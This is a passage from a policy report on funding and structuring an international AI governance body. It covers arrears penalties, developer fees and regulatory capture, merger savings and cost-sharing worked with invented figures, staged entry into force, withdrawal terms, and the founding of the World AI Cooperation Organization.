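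The comparison with ozone is imperfect because the Montreal Protocol lists the chemicals to phase out, so a committee can tell what a country needs to replace, whereas "access to AI" could mean anything from a few trained evaluators to a national data centre. The fund would quickly run out of money if it tried to supply data centres. Its rules should limit it at first to things that help countries take part in the sub-agreements, such as staff for an incident office, time at an approved laboratory, and the computing power to repeat a published test. This would also give governments a practical reason to join the evaluation protocol.

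### When members do not pay

The General Assembly describes paying for the UN as an obligation of membership, but it still has to urge members to pay "in full, on time and without imposing conditions". The chemicals conventions use softer language, with an "indicative" scale of contributions and payments "expected" by 1 January. An AI convention should say that parties must pay.

The Basel rules penalise parties that fall behind on their contributions. A party that is two years behind cannot sit on the conference's bureau, and one that is four years behind loses its vote unless the conference decides otherwise. The least developed countries, small island states and any party that keeps to an agreed payment plan of up to six years are exempt. *Important information for Parties in Arrears*, from the Secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions, invites all debtors to pay what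 they owe or agree on such a plan.

Losing a vote is a mild penalty in a body that adopts its budget by consensus, and the rules do not say that a party in debt can no longer block consensus. The Rotterdam parties have added a more practical penalty, which denies help with travel to workshops and informal meetings to any party four years behind without a payment plan. But this affects only countries that need the help, not a rich government that withholds its contribution to make a political point.

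Arrears can also grow much larger than a year's bill. At the end of June 2026, Iran still owed the mercury convention $82,824 from earlier years, nearly seven times its 2026 contribution (Minamata Convention, 2026). The figures do not include a reason. Sanctions make it hard for some governments to send dollars abroad, so an AI body should be ready to accept other currencies, as the UN does for part of its members' contributions.

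The parties to the invented agreements exchange services that governments want, so they could create stronger incentives to pay. A party two years behind on its contributions to the evaluation protocol could lose the right to have its developers' models tested until it agreed on a payment plan. But the body should never withhold incident warnings, because an attack that one country missed could spread to the others.

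### When donors choose the programme

Voluntary money can change what a body does even if nobody intends it to. *Financial Needs for Voluntary-Funded Activities 2026-2027*, from the Secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions, briefly describes projects for potential donors. All the parties have approved the activities, but donors decide which take place. In the Basel budget, training and capacity-building have $5.35 million in planned voluntary money and nothing from the core budget. Even for the committee that reviews compliance, more than half of the planned money is voluntary.

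Chernikov and Fernández Opazo reported that earmarked contributions, which donors restrict to particular purposes, made up 59% of UNEP's revenue in 2023 and 77% of the World Health Organization's. The shares were 40% at the IAEA and 10% at the ITU, the two agencies that Balakrishnan suggested as examples for AI. A technical agency can therefore avoid relying heavily on earmarked money, though these figures do not measure whether the ITU does better work as a result.

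A partial remedy is to ask donors to fund a theme instead of a project. UNEP launched three thematic funds in 2022, for climate, nature and pollution, according to Third World Network, a campaigning group. An AI body could accept a donation for "evaluation capacity in Africa" but refuse one that named the developer to test. It should take no earmarked money for inspections or for investigating incidents.

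A shared secretariat also makes it easy for one treaty's members to pay for another's work, as happened with the dolphin agreement. In a 2011 decision published by InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, the Basel parties said joint activities should not divert resources from the work each convention needed. Yet the 2025 budget decisions allow the executive secretaries, as a last resort, to draw up to $188,506 from the balances of the three general funds if staff cost more than planned. That is sensible for conventions with similar members and a single staff, but the compute parties should not agree to it, because most of the parent body's members have no part in inspections.

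The UN's cash crisis of 2025–26 has exposed another weakness of relying on a host. In planning its 2026–27 budget, UNEP assumed that earmarked money would run at only 70% of its 2024 spending level, and it adjusted its regular budget to the cuts under the UN80 reform. A trust fund should stop a host from spending a treaty's money on its own shortfall, but it does not guarantee the services that come with the fund. UNEP's income from support charges falls when its projects shrink, but it still needs roughly the same payroll system and lawyers. A treaty that has paid its 13% charge in full could therefore wait longer for a contract or a new member of staff. The compute inspectorate could protect itself by hiring a few administrators and buying only routine services from the parent body.

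### Charging AI companies

The companies that build frontier models could pay fees to fund part of the body's work. They create the need for it and have far more money than most of the governments that would otherwise pay. Fee income would also rise with the number of models to test, unlike a budget agreed two years in advance.

The UN system has a little experience with fees. WIPO is funded by assessed contributions and fees, and UNOPS, which runs projects for others, relies on fees alone, according to Chernikov and Fernández Opazo. But UNEP gets very little from business. Chile's delegate pointed out in 2025 that private-sector contributions came to only $1.1 million, Third World Network reported.

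WIPO is an encouraging example, but an AI evaluator would have a harder job because it would depend on very few companies and might have to tell one of them that its new model is unsafe. If those companies paid for most of the testing, the evaluator's managers would know that delaying a release meant losing a fee and that an angry developer could take its next model to a more lenient laboratory. Even without bribes, the staff could gradually come to see the developers as customers, which is the most likely form of regulatory capture.

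Larger fees would make the protocol more dependent on the developers whose models it tests. If the 40 parties tested ten models a year and charged $400,000 for each, the fees would raise $4 million. That would cover half of the $8 million they spend on computing power and laboratories, while governments would pay for all the evaluators. If a developer with four of the ten models refused to pay, the protocol would lose $1.6 million. A reserve of 15% of its annual budget, about $2 million, could cover that loss for a year, so the evaluators could fail the developer's models without leaving the protocol short of money.

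Drafters can weaken the link between payment and results in several other ways. Each government could collect the fee from companies in its country and pass it on, so that evaluators never bill developers. The fee should be due before testing starts, be the same whatever the result, and include the cost of at least one retest. The secretariat should choose the laboratory. Any surplus should go into the reserve rather than next year's salaries, because staff whose pay depends on a surplus will want more models to test.

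Donations of computing power need the same caution. A developer that gave the evaluators free use of its data centre could see how much testing they did and when, and could withdraw the offer after a bad result, so paying the market price is safer.

Fees make little sense for the other two agreements. A charge for reporting an incident would discourage companies from reporting it. Inspections exist because the 15 governments do not fully trust one another's declarations, and inspectors paid by a rival's largest AI company would not reassure them.

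## Calculating what a merger saves and dividing the shared costs

Finance ministries will ask whether one secretariat for AI would cost less than several. The answer depends on economies of scale, which an organisation has if its average costs fall as it does more work. A secretariat has them because some of its costs are fixed. It needs a head, legal advice, accounts, a computer system and a conference whether governments report ten incidents a year or a thousand. Other costs, such as evaluators' salaries, inspectors' flights and rented computing power, grow with the work.

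Merging mainly reduces fixed costs. Four merged offices need only one head, but they still need enough inspectors to cover all their data centres. Even fixed costs eventually rise as the office grows, because a payroll officer who can handle 30 staff may need a colleague when there are 100. A merged office therefore costs less than the separate offices combined, but more than any one of them.

### Four offices or one

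In the invented example, the parent convention and the three sub-agreements start with four separate secretariats, each with fixed costs of $3 million a year. Their programmes cost $2 million a year for the parent, $3 million for incident reporting, $10 million for model evaluation and $20 million for compute verification. The total is $47 million a year, of which $12 million is fixed. The table shows how a merger might reduce the fixed part, using invented figures in millions of dollars a year.

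| Fixed cost (invented) | Each office | Four offices | Merged core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and deputies | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Legal advice | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Finance and recruitment | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| IT | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Meetings | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 |

The head's office shrinks most. Legal advice shrinks less because each of the four treaties still has its own legal questions, and IT shrinks least because the inspectors' files need a separate system. With a $7 million core and the same $35 million of programmes, the merged body costs $42 million a year, which saves $5 million, or about 11%.

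The programmes cost the same with or without the merger, so they don't change the $5 million saving, but they do change the percentage saved. If each programme cost only $1 million, the same merger would save $5 million out of $16 million, about 31%. The percentage saved by merging small offices is therefore a poor guide for a body with a large inspectorate.

A $5 million budget for the parent body is realistic. The Basel Convention's approved budget was about $4.8 million for 2016 and $4.6 million for 2017, although it already shared its staff with two other treaties by then. Overheads tend to be a smaller share of larger budgets. The merged core in the example takes 17% of the budget, but it would take 64% if the programmes cost $1 million each. UNFPA (2025), the UN's agency for sexual and reproductive health, planned to spend 9.2% of its resources for 2026–29 on what it calls enabling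 functions, though the comparison is rough because organisations define overheads differently.

### What can use up the saving

Merging also adds costs. The $7 million core covers managers who coordinate the four teams, but not the time specialists spend on coordination. If each of the 68 people in the three invented teams spent two extra hours a week in internal meetings, the body would lose the equivalent of 3.4 full-time posts. At the Geneva rate of $225,000 a post, that is about $765,000 a year, or 15% of the saving. This cost would not appear in the budget, because salaries would stay the same while staff tested fewer models.

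A new host's charge could cancel the saving. A 13% charge on $42 million is about $5.5 million, which would make the merged body slightly more expensive than the four separate ones. The charge does less harm if it pays for services that the core would otherwise provide. For the merger to break even, the host would have to replace about $400,000 of the core's spending. To preserve the full saving, it would have to replace $4.8 million of the $7 million, which seems unlikely, because a host's payroll office cannot do the head's work or run the conferences.

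The charge reduces the merger's saving only if it is new. If all four offices already paid 13% to a host, merging them would reduce the charge too, and the saving would rise to $5.65 million.

### Dividing the core costs

The members still have to decide who pays for the $7 million core. Equal shares are the simplest method, and the chemicals conventions have used them for at least one small joint activity. A budget table for 2016–17 published by InforMEA splits the $12,000 for coordination between their scientific bodies equally, at $4,000 per convention. The members could also charge each agreement in proportion to its programme. The table below compares both methods with a mixed rule, again in millions of dollars a year.

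| Agreement (invented) | Fixed costs alone | Equal shares | By programme size | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent convention | 3.0 | 1.75 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Incident reporting | 3.0 | 1.75 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Model evaluation | 3.0 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Compute verification | 3.0 | 1.75 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

Charging by programme size makes the compute agreement pay $4 million for services that would cost it $3 million alone. Its members would have a reason to leave, even though the merger saves money overall. Economists call what an agreement would pay on its own its stand-alone cost, and treat that as the upper limit on a fair share.

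Each agreement's share also has a lower limit, which is the amount that agreement adds to the cost of the core. Suppose the core would cost $5.8 million if it served only three of the four agreements. Each agreement then adds $1.2 million, and the others subsidise any agreement that pays less. Under programme shares, the parent convention and incident reporting both pay well below $1.2 million, while equal shares keep all four agreements between the limits.

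The 15 compute governments might tolerate an unfair share because they also pay into the other budgets. Suppose they belong to all four agreements and provide half the money for the other three. If they stay under programme shares, they pay $4 million for compute and half of the remaining $3 million, for a total of $5.5 million. If they leave, they pay $3 million for their own office and half of the $5.8 million core, or $5.9 million, so staying saves them $0.4 million. But a government that joined only the compute agreement, as the United States or China might, would be overcharged for compute and gain nothing from cheaper incident reporting.

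Equal shares also have a weakness, because they ignore how much each agreement uses the core. An inspectorate that files hundreds of travel claims should pay more for the finance office than a team that rarely travels. The mixed rule in the table therefore divides $4 million of general costs equally and charges the other $3 million by use. The assumed shares of use are 10% for the parent convention, 20% for incident reporting, 30% for model evaluation and 40% for compute verification. Under this rule, every agreement pays less than it would alone and more than it adds to the total cost.

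The parties should also agree that no share may exceed the stand-alone cost. They should have someone independent estimate that cost before the merger, which would give them the baseline the chemicals conventions lacked.

### How existing bodies charge for shared services

The UN organisations in Vienna have divided such costs for decades. The UN, the IAEA and UNIDO signed an agreement on common services in 1977, and the CTBTO joined in 1998, according to UNIDO's *Terms of Reference* (2006). One organisation provides each service. For example, the UN's Vienna office runs security, UNIDO manages the buildings and the IAEA provides medical care.

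Some organisations use only some of the shared services. The United Nations' *Section 29G Administration, Vienna* shows that the IAEA used the UN office's interpreters but not its other conference services. The formula in a memorandum from UNIDO (2004) assigned 52.79% of the cost of running the buildings to the IAEA, 21.94% to the UN's Vienna office, 16.40% to UNIDO and 8.87% to the CTBTO. So a large inspectorate can pay more than half of a shared bill and still stay in the arrangement, at least for maintenance and cleaning, where a bigger organisation probably does cause more of the cost.

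Formulas like this need revising as the organisations change, but a better formula redistributes costs among members without necessarily reducing the total. When the Vienna office planned a review of its cost-sharing method for 2010–11, the United Nations warned that the review might not produce savings in that period.

Charging by use requires knowing what each service costs. The Inter-institutional Working Group on regulatory agencies' *Analytical fiches 20-30* (2010) recommends activity-based budgeting for European Union agencies. This method assigns staff, rent and other resources to the activity that uses them. It shows the full cost of each activity but takes years to introduce. EU auditors found in 2008 that none of the agencies they examined had fully introduced it.

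The same working group reported that the EU's translation centre had overcharged the agencies it serves, which the group linked to poor costing, the centre's monopoly, or both. The centre limited the damage by returning its yearly surpluses to its clients. An AI body would face the same risk if the parent body sold payroll or legal advice to the compute inspectorate. The parent body should also return its yearly surpluses, and the inspectorate should be free to buy routine services elsewhere.

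Keeping the inspectors separate would cost an estimated $1.8 million a year more than a full merger. Three agreements would share a $5.8 million core and the inspectorate would spend $3 million on its own office, bringing fixed costs to $8.8 million. If the 15 compute parties covered the whole difference, they would pay an average of $120,000 each a year, a modest price for keeping control of the files from their data centres. They could reduce this by buying some services from the parent body.

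### The cost of changing over

A merger costs money before it saves any. The four offices might have to break leases, pay severance, move their records to one computer system and rewrite contracts. If these one-off costs came to $10 million in the invented example, a simple payback calculation shows that the $5 million annual saving would cover them in two years.

That is too optimistic, because savings start slowly. The assumed savings in the next table are 15% of the full yearly amount in the first year, 33% in the second, 66% in the third and 100% in the fourth. A quarter of the one-off costs are assumed to fall in the first year, half in the second and a quarter in the third.

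| Year (invented, $ million) | Saving | One-off cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.50 | −1.75 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 5.00 | −5.10 |
| 3 | 3.30 | 2.50 | −4.30 |
| 4 | 5.00 | None | +0.70 |

The merger now takes almost four years to pay for itself, and members must find about $5 million before then.

The timing comes from the most detailed recent estimate for a UN merger. The Secretary-General has proposed combining UNFPA with UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, and the two agencies hired the consultancy EY to cost the plan. UNFPA and UN Women's *Executive Board Requests under the UN80 Initiative* (2026) puts the savings at $27.7–35.1 million a year by 2030. The one-off costs are $36.9–69.2 million, including $13.2–16.7 million for joining the IT systems and $11.0–16.7 million in severance for about 110 posts. Depending on where the figures fall in these ranges, the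 agencies would recover their costs between 2029 and 2031, and by the end of 2030 they could be anywhere from $9.9 million behind to $38.2 million ahead.

EY had only about two and a half weeks for the work and described its figures as orders of magnitude. The figures are still useful because EY separated the savings from the one-off costs and gave a range for each. According to UNFPA and UN Women, the agencies' boards had asked for separate, verifiable figures, the assumptions behind them and the likely sources of funding. Members of an AI body should ask for the same before they vote.

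EY also costed closer cooperation without a merger, and its estimates suggest that shared services may not be a cheap first step. The agencies would save $9.7–15.4 million a year after one-off costs of $22.5–39.6 million, so by the end of 2030 they could be between $10.5 million ahead and $18.8 million behind. Joining the IT systems costs the same whether or not the agencies merge, but cooperation leaves most of the duplicate managers in place. In a separate paper, UNFPA and UN Women also expect common reporting between separate agencies to add administrative and coordination work.

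Much of this expense comes from connecting systems that already exist. The founders of an AI body have no systems yet, so if they buy one finance system and one personnel system at the start, they can share services without paying to replace anything.

The merger that created UN Women in 2010 gives reason to be cautious about forecasts of merger savings. McGovern, Bencomo and Babbar (2026), in *UNFPA-UN Women Merger Cost Benefit Analysis*, report that combining its four predecessors cost at least $18–20 million over three years. The only saving they found on record was a 12% cut in the rent for its New York office. They wrote for an advocacy coalition, and the merger may have produced savings that nobody recorded. Even so, it is a poor precedent to offer a finance ministry, because its members cannot show what they saved.

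McGovern and colleagues also argue that the proposed merger would save nothing, because the agencies would have to reinvest the money. This is an overstatement, since reinvesting the savings would let the same budget pay for more work, as the parties to the chemicals conventions intended when they kept their budgets unchanged.

### How good the research is

Few studies examine economies of scale in international organisations, and few of those concern treaty secretariats. Malki (2008), in *A benchmarking model for measuring the efficiency of a humanitarian aid program*, found economies of scale by comparing the labour productivity of organisations in one charity's aid programme. Delivering aid is more repetitive than negotiating a testing standard, so the result is weak evidence about the cost of an AI secretariat.

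MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, reports that the World Food Programme's overheads have fallen relative to its operating costs. Economies of scale could explain this, but so could ordinary cost-cutting.

Larger figures come from the European Union's executive agencies, which run grant programmes for the European Commission. The consultancy Technopolis Group says its analysis found savings of €702 million, more than an earlier forecast. But a 2013 analysis cited by the Commission compared the agencies with keeping the work in-house. If Technopolis made the same comparison, the €702 million measures the savings from moving work out of the Commission, not from merging two agencies, and some of it may come from cheaper staff contracts.

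Some economists doubt that the costs of international organisations depend on their workload, because officials gain from running a larger office and member governments supervise them only loosely. A merged secretariat could then spend its savings on itself, for instance by adding deputies for each of the four agreements. Members can prevent this by writing the lower core budget into the merger decision.

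The UNFPA case allows a rough check on the invented figures. Health Policy Watch's *Controversy Over Merger Between UN Women and UNFPA Continues* gives the agencies' combined expenses for 2024 as about $2.2 billion, so EY's estimate is a saving of 1.3% to 1.6%. That is far below 11%, as expected when programmes are so large.

EY expects savings of $5.5–8.5 million on headquarters administration and oversight, and McGovern and colleagues put the two agencies' combined headquarters administration at about $55 million. That is a reduction of 10% to 15%, well below the 42% cut in fixed costs in the invented merger. The two sources may define headquarters costs differently, and EY left out savings that a wider UN plan for shared services should bring anyway. The invented merger also combines four tiny offices, which duplicate more work than two large ones.

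But if the AI merger reduced fixed costs by only 10% to 15%, it would save $1.2 million to $1.8 million a year. With the same one-off costs of $10 million and the same slow start, it would take roughly seven to ten years to pay for itself.

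## Starting in stages and providing for withdrawal

Founders who buy shared systems at the start avoid much of the cost of a later merger, but the three hypothetical agreements are unlikely to start on the same day. A treaty normally enters into force, and so binds governments, only after enough of them have ratified it, which can take years. Somebody has to hire staff and write inspection manuals in the meantime.

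### Working before a treaty is in force

An existing office can fill the gap as an interim secretariat. The UN team that had served the climate negotiations, for example, stayed on until the climate convention held its first conference in 1995. Governments can also carry out the new duties voluntarily. When they adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998, they agreed to apply its rules straight away, more than five years before it entered into force. Incident reporting could begin this way, because a government can usually warn others about an attack without passing a new law.

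Inspections need more preparation, so signatories can set up a preparatory commission, a temporary organisation that trains staff, tests equipment and drafts rules for the permanent one. Signatories to the nuclear test-ban treaty created one through CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996). The commission has standing as an international organisation, so it could sign contracts from the start. All signatories, including those that have not ratified the treaty, pay for it on an adjusted UN scale, and those more than a year behind on payments normally lose their vote. If members cannot reach consensus on a question of substance, the chairman delays the vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority is enough.

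Even with these powers, the start was slow. More than 100 states attended the first session in November 1996 but adjourned without making any substantive decisions, according to the Acronym Institute. The staff began work in Vienna the following March.

### Two preparatory commissions

The Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar commission, which worked in The Hague from February 1993. The convention was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, and the convention took effect on 29 April 1997. The commission then handed over to the OPCW, whose inspectors made their first visits that June.

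Neither the United States nor Russia had ratified the convention when the countdown began. The United States did so four days before the deadline, and Russia followed in November. American supporters had warned the Senate that countries outside the convention could not sit on the Executive Council or supply inspectors. The deadline probably helped, but the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons under its own law, so it gave up fairly little by joining. A government would give up more by opening its data centres to inspectors.

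The test-ban treaty will enter into force only when 44 named states have all ratified it. According to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, 178 countries have ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 have not. The United States and China are among the nine. The temporary commission has now lasted three decades.

The CTBTO has still built most of what the treaty requires. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified monitoring stations out of a planned 321. The network has detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to the CTBTO (2026). The United States and China both host stations, and the commission certified another in China in 2025. A government can evidently do a good deal of practical work under a treaty it has not ratified.

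But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. Only 50 of the 89 countries that host monitoring facilities have signed agreements with the commission on matters such as tax and customs exemptions. Members have also frozen its budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, and some of its equipment is wearing out.

A compute inspectorate stuck at this stage would be less useful than the test-ban network. A seismic station can detect an explosion in a country that never agreed to host one, but an inspector cannot measure a data centre's computing power nearly as well from abroad. An AI commission could collect voluntary declarations, train inspectors and practise inspections in the data centres of willing companies. Its founding text should set a date, perhaps four years after signature, for the states that have ratified to decide whether to start without the others.

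### A small secretariat for the AI summits

Governments could also build on the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Each host has organised its summit largely in its own way. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) recommend a hybrid secretariat, in which a small core team stays from one summit to the next and each host adds its own staff.

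Countries would bid to host, with hosting rotating between regions, and a core group of leading AI countries would choose the winner two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together. Under the proposed timetable, governments would name the next three hosts and start setting up the secretariat within six months. Over the following six months, they would agree on membership rules and handover procedures. After a year, they would review the arrangement and consider whether it needed more support.

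This is a cheap way to start and avoids creating a large office before anyone knows what it should do. Velasco and colleagues also warn that too many formal rules could make national leaders less interested, and that the early summits worked because of their interest. They had only two summits to judge from, so this is more an informed opinion than a finding. Their warning about the choice of host is easier to check. A secretariat at the OECD, for instance, might put off China, which is not a member.

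The core team could run a trial of incident reporting, but it would be a poor interim secretariat for the invented convention. Velasco and colleagues suggest a core group of 15 countries and the European Union, which would leave most of the 60 parties with little control over the staff. They would also include leading AI companies in the core discussions, possibly as observers. Including them is useful at a summit but unsuitable at a meeting to plan inspections of those companies.

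### Whose ratification counts

The rule for entry into force determines whether one government can block an agreement for everyone else. The table applies four possible rules to the hypothetical compute agreement, assuming for illustration that the United States has 60% of the world's relevant computing power and China has 20%.

| Rule (invented) | Closest precedent | If the United States stays out | If China stays out |
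|---|---|---|---|
| Any ten states | Chemical Weapons Convention | Starts, but covers at most 40% of computing power | Starts, and covers at most 80% |
| Ten states, including both powers | Test-ban treaty | Never starts | Never starts |
| Ten states with 55% of computing power | Kyoto Protocol | Never starts | Can start |
| Ten states to open the office, both powers to begin inspections | None exact | Office opens, but inspections wait | Office opens, but inspections wait |

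Few governments want to admit inspectors while their main rival keeps them out. Requiring named states to ratify before a treaty takes effect guarantees that they will not have to, but it also gives each named state a veto, which it can use without explaining itself. The test-ban treaty's members have held 14 conferences on how to bring it into force, and they would have to amend the treaty to stop requiring a missing state's ratification.

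A threshold based on shares can accidentally give one country a veto, even though it seems more flexible. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to join, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, several months after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the WTO. A threshold based on shares of computing power would also require governments to agree on how much each country has before any inspector has checked.

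The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America offers a way around the veto. It set demanding conditions for entry into force but let each government waive them for itself. Brazil and Chile ratified without a waiver and waited, while their neighbours applied the treaty among themselves. The compute agreement could use the last rule in the table with a similar waiver. Governments that wanted inspections immediately could accept them from one another, and the rest would be bound once both powers had joined.

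The other two agreements need only a set number of ratifications to take effect, perhaps 20 for the convention and ten for model evaluation. Incident reports are useful even if neither power takes part. Evaluation would suffer more without the United States, because the protocol could not require most of the leading developers to submit their models. The parties could still require testing before those models are sold in their own markets.

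### Clauses for merging or separating later

Members may later want to combine the staff of agreements that started at different times, or to separate staff who are already shared. The treaties should set a date for considering such changes, such as five years after the second agreement enters into force, with an independent evaluation beforehand. Each agreement's governing body should have to consent to any change, as in the chemicals merger.

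Under a brief clause in the test-ban resolution, the commission's assets, obligations and functions will pass to the permanent organisation at its first conference, and the commission will cease to exist when that conference ends. This is enough when one body simply replaces another. A merger or separation raises more questions, because the old members still have different interests afterwards. The following terms would settle most of those questions.

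| Matter (invented terms) | If the secretariats merge | If an agreement leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Each governing body must agree | Its own parties decide, with a year's notice |
| Staff | Keep their contracts, grades and pension rights | Specialists may move with the agreement |
| Money | Each agreement keeps a separate fund | It takes its fund and its share of any common reserve |
| Records | Existing limits on access continue | It takes its files, and the parent deletes its copies |
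| Old debts and claims | The parties that incurred them still pay | The parties that incurred them still pay |

The right to leave makes it easier to agree to a merger. The 40 parties to the evaluation agreement would risk less by combining their staff with the incident team if they could take back their evaluators and test questions after a few bad years. If they leave, they should still have to pay their share of any long lease or computer contract that the parent body signed on their behalf, so that the other members don't have to cover it.

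### How much notice a departing government should give

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no withdrawal clause can withdraw only if all the other parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Drafters who want a reliable right of withdrawal, or a notice period, therefore have to include it in the treaty.

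Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit rules of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most cover only withdrawal by a single state. Notice periods range from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the Paris Agreement requires one year. Several arms treaties also require the departing state to name the "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests.

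Finke proposes that the NATO countries and China sign a five-year treaty capping the computing power used to train a model. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A government could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

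Finke bases the four months on construction times. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, so a shorter notice period would let members respond before the outsider's data centre was ready. If no such outsider existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because governments have disputed the use of such clauses in earlier treaties. For example, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise it.

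A rule based on this reasoning would protect the government that leaves better than those that stay. A member could legally build a large data centre, give notice when it was nearly finished, and start an unlimited training run four months later. The others would learn of the plan too late to match it. Under the invented compute agreement, which requires declarations and inspections but sets no cap, a departing state gains less and the others can accept a longer notice period. Six months would leave time for a last round of inspections, which the departing state should have to accept.

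Financial contributions need a separate rule, since even six months is much shorter than a two-year budget. A government could stop accepting inspectors after six months but still owe contributions until the budget period ended.

### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The full list in the Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the climate convention, UN Women and UNFPA, but not the IAEA, the ITU or the OPCW. The United States therefore stayed in some technical agencies and inspectorates, though it was still reviewing other memberships.

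For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits, which is not yet a legal exit. The United States gave formal notice to the climate convention seven weeks after the order, and that notice takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The year's notice keeps the country legally bound until then, but by that date it will have been absent in practice for about two years. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* (2026) reports that the country had already stopped paying and sent no delegation to meetings in 2025.

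States can also withdraw from looser forms of agreement. The Associated Press reported that the United States gave notice in September that it was leaving the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which is one of the Council's partial agreements.

### Whether leaving the parent means leaving everything

A government that leaves the climate convention automatically leaves its protocols. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. It could return only if it were a party to the convention, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) explains. American lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without a new two-thirds vote in the Senate.

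When the agreements are linked, a government gives up more by leaving, which may deter one that values any of them. But a quarrel over one subject can also end cooperation on another. Suppose a government with large data centres leaves the invented convention because it objects to paying for training in poorer countries. If the compute agreement is an ordinary protocol, inspections in that country also end, although nobody had complained about them.

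The compute agreement should therefore continue to bind a party that leaves the convention, and the parties can provide for this in either an open protocol or a separate treaty. The model evaluation agreement should stay linked to the convention, because the parent body signs the contracts and employs the staff for evaluations. A government should be able to leave either agreement and remain in the convention, but it could not drop incident reporting alone, because that duty is a chapter of the convention.

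### Filling the gap in the budget

The United States normally provided about 22% of the climate secretariat's core budget. Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover the missing US contribution, according to Carbon Brief. An AI inspectorate should not rely on philanthropists to replace lost funding, and it would have to refuse such help from a donor with a large stake in an AI company.

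In the earlier example of a $20 million compute budget, the largest party pays $4.4 million and the other 14 together pay $15.6 million. If the largest party leaves and the budget stays the same, the others' bills rise by 28%. A party that paid $2.34 million would owe $3 million. The inspectorate would have fewer sites to visit, so it could probably cut some travel and a few posts, but not its computer system or legal advice.

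The reserve suggested earlier, equal to the largest contribution, would pay for one year of adjustment. It is more dependable than a rule that the departing state must keep paying, since a government that has decided to leave may ignore the bill. The treaty should also require the remaining parties to adopt a revised budget and scale of contributions within that year.

### Confidential data after an exit

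After a government withdraws, the secretariat still holds its confidential information, and the government still holds confidential information from other countries. Britain's withdrawal agreement with the European Union dealt with both problems. EU confidentiality rules continued to apply to protected information that British authorities already held, and the Union could not treat data it had received from Britain differently just because Britain had left.

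An AI treaty needs to state the same two promises expressly. Inspectors should keep their findings about the departing state under the old access rules, because deleting them would let a government leave the treaty to erase evidence of a violation. They could return or destroy commercial details, such as floor plans, once any dispute is over. The secretariat should cut off the government's access to shared files on the day its membership ends, but keep sending it urgent incident warnings, as it would to a party in arrears.

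Information that the government already holds is harder to protect, because nobody can verify that it has deleted every copy. The evaluation staff would have to replace any secret test questions the government has seen. They could limit the damage by never sending governments complete test sets. The compute parties could let officials read inspection reports on the inspectorate's machines without keeping copies.

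## Testing the published designs for AI bodies

Rules for a staged start or a partial exit are useful only if a body has parts that can start or leave on their own, and the published designs for AI bodies differ a good deal on this. Of the six designs compared here, one is a treaty that governments have signed, and researchers proposed the other five between 2023 and 2026. The same five questions apply to each: what narrower agreements would it have, who would employ the staff, which parts would have legal personality, who would pay, and could some states go ahead without the rest?

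### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Ten of them are African and twelve are Asian, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), and the others include Russia, Brazil and Serbia. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam signed two weeks later (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

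The Russian outlet 360.ru published a list of the first 29 countries to join, which includes no EU or G7 country. It does include Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, whose leaders backed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September. These governments evidently saw no conflict between joining a Chinese-led organisation and asking the UN to explore another.

The official announcements only partly answer the five questions, although Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement itself. The announcements mention no narrower agreements. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, which suggests that it will have its own legal personality. A second Xinhua report lists organisational structure, decision-making and membership among the agreement's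 subjects but names no organs. Finance is not on that list, which may be incomplete. The announcements also don't say who will appoint the head of staff or how many people WAICO will employ.

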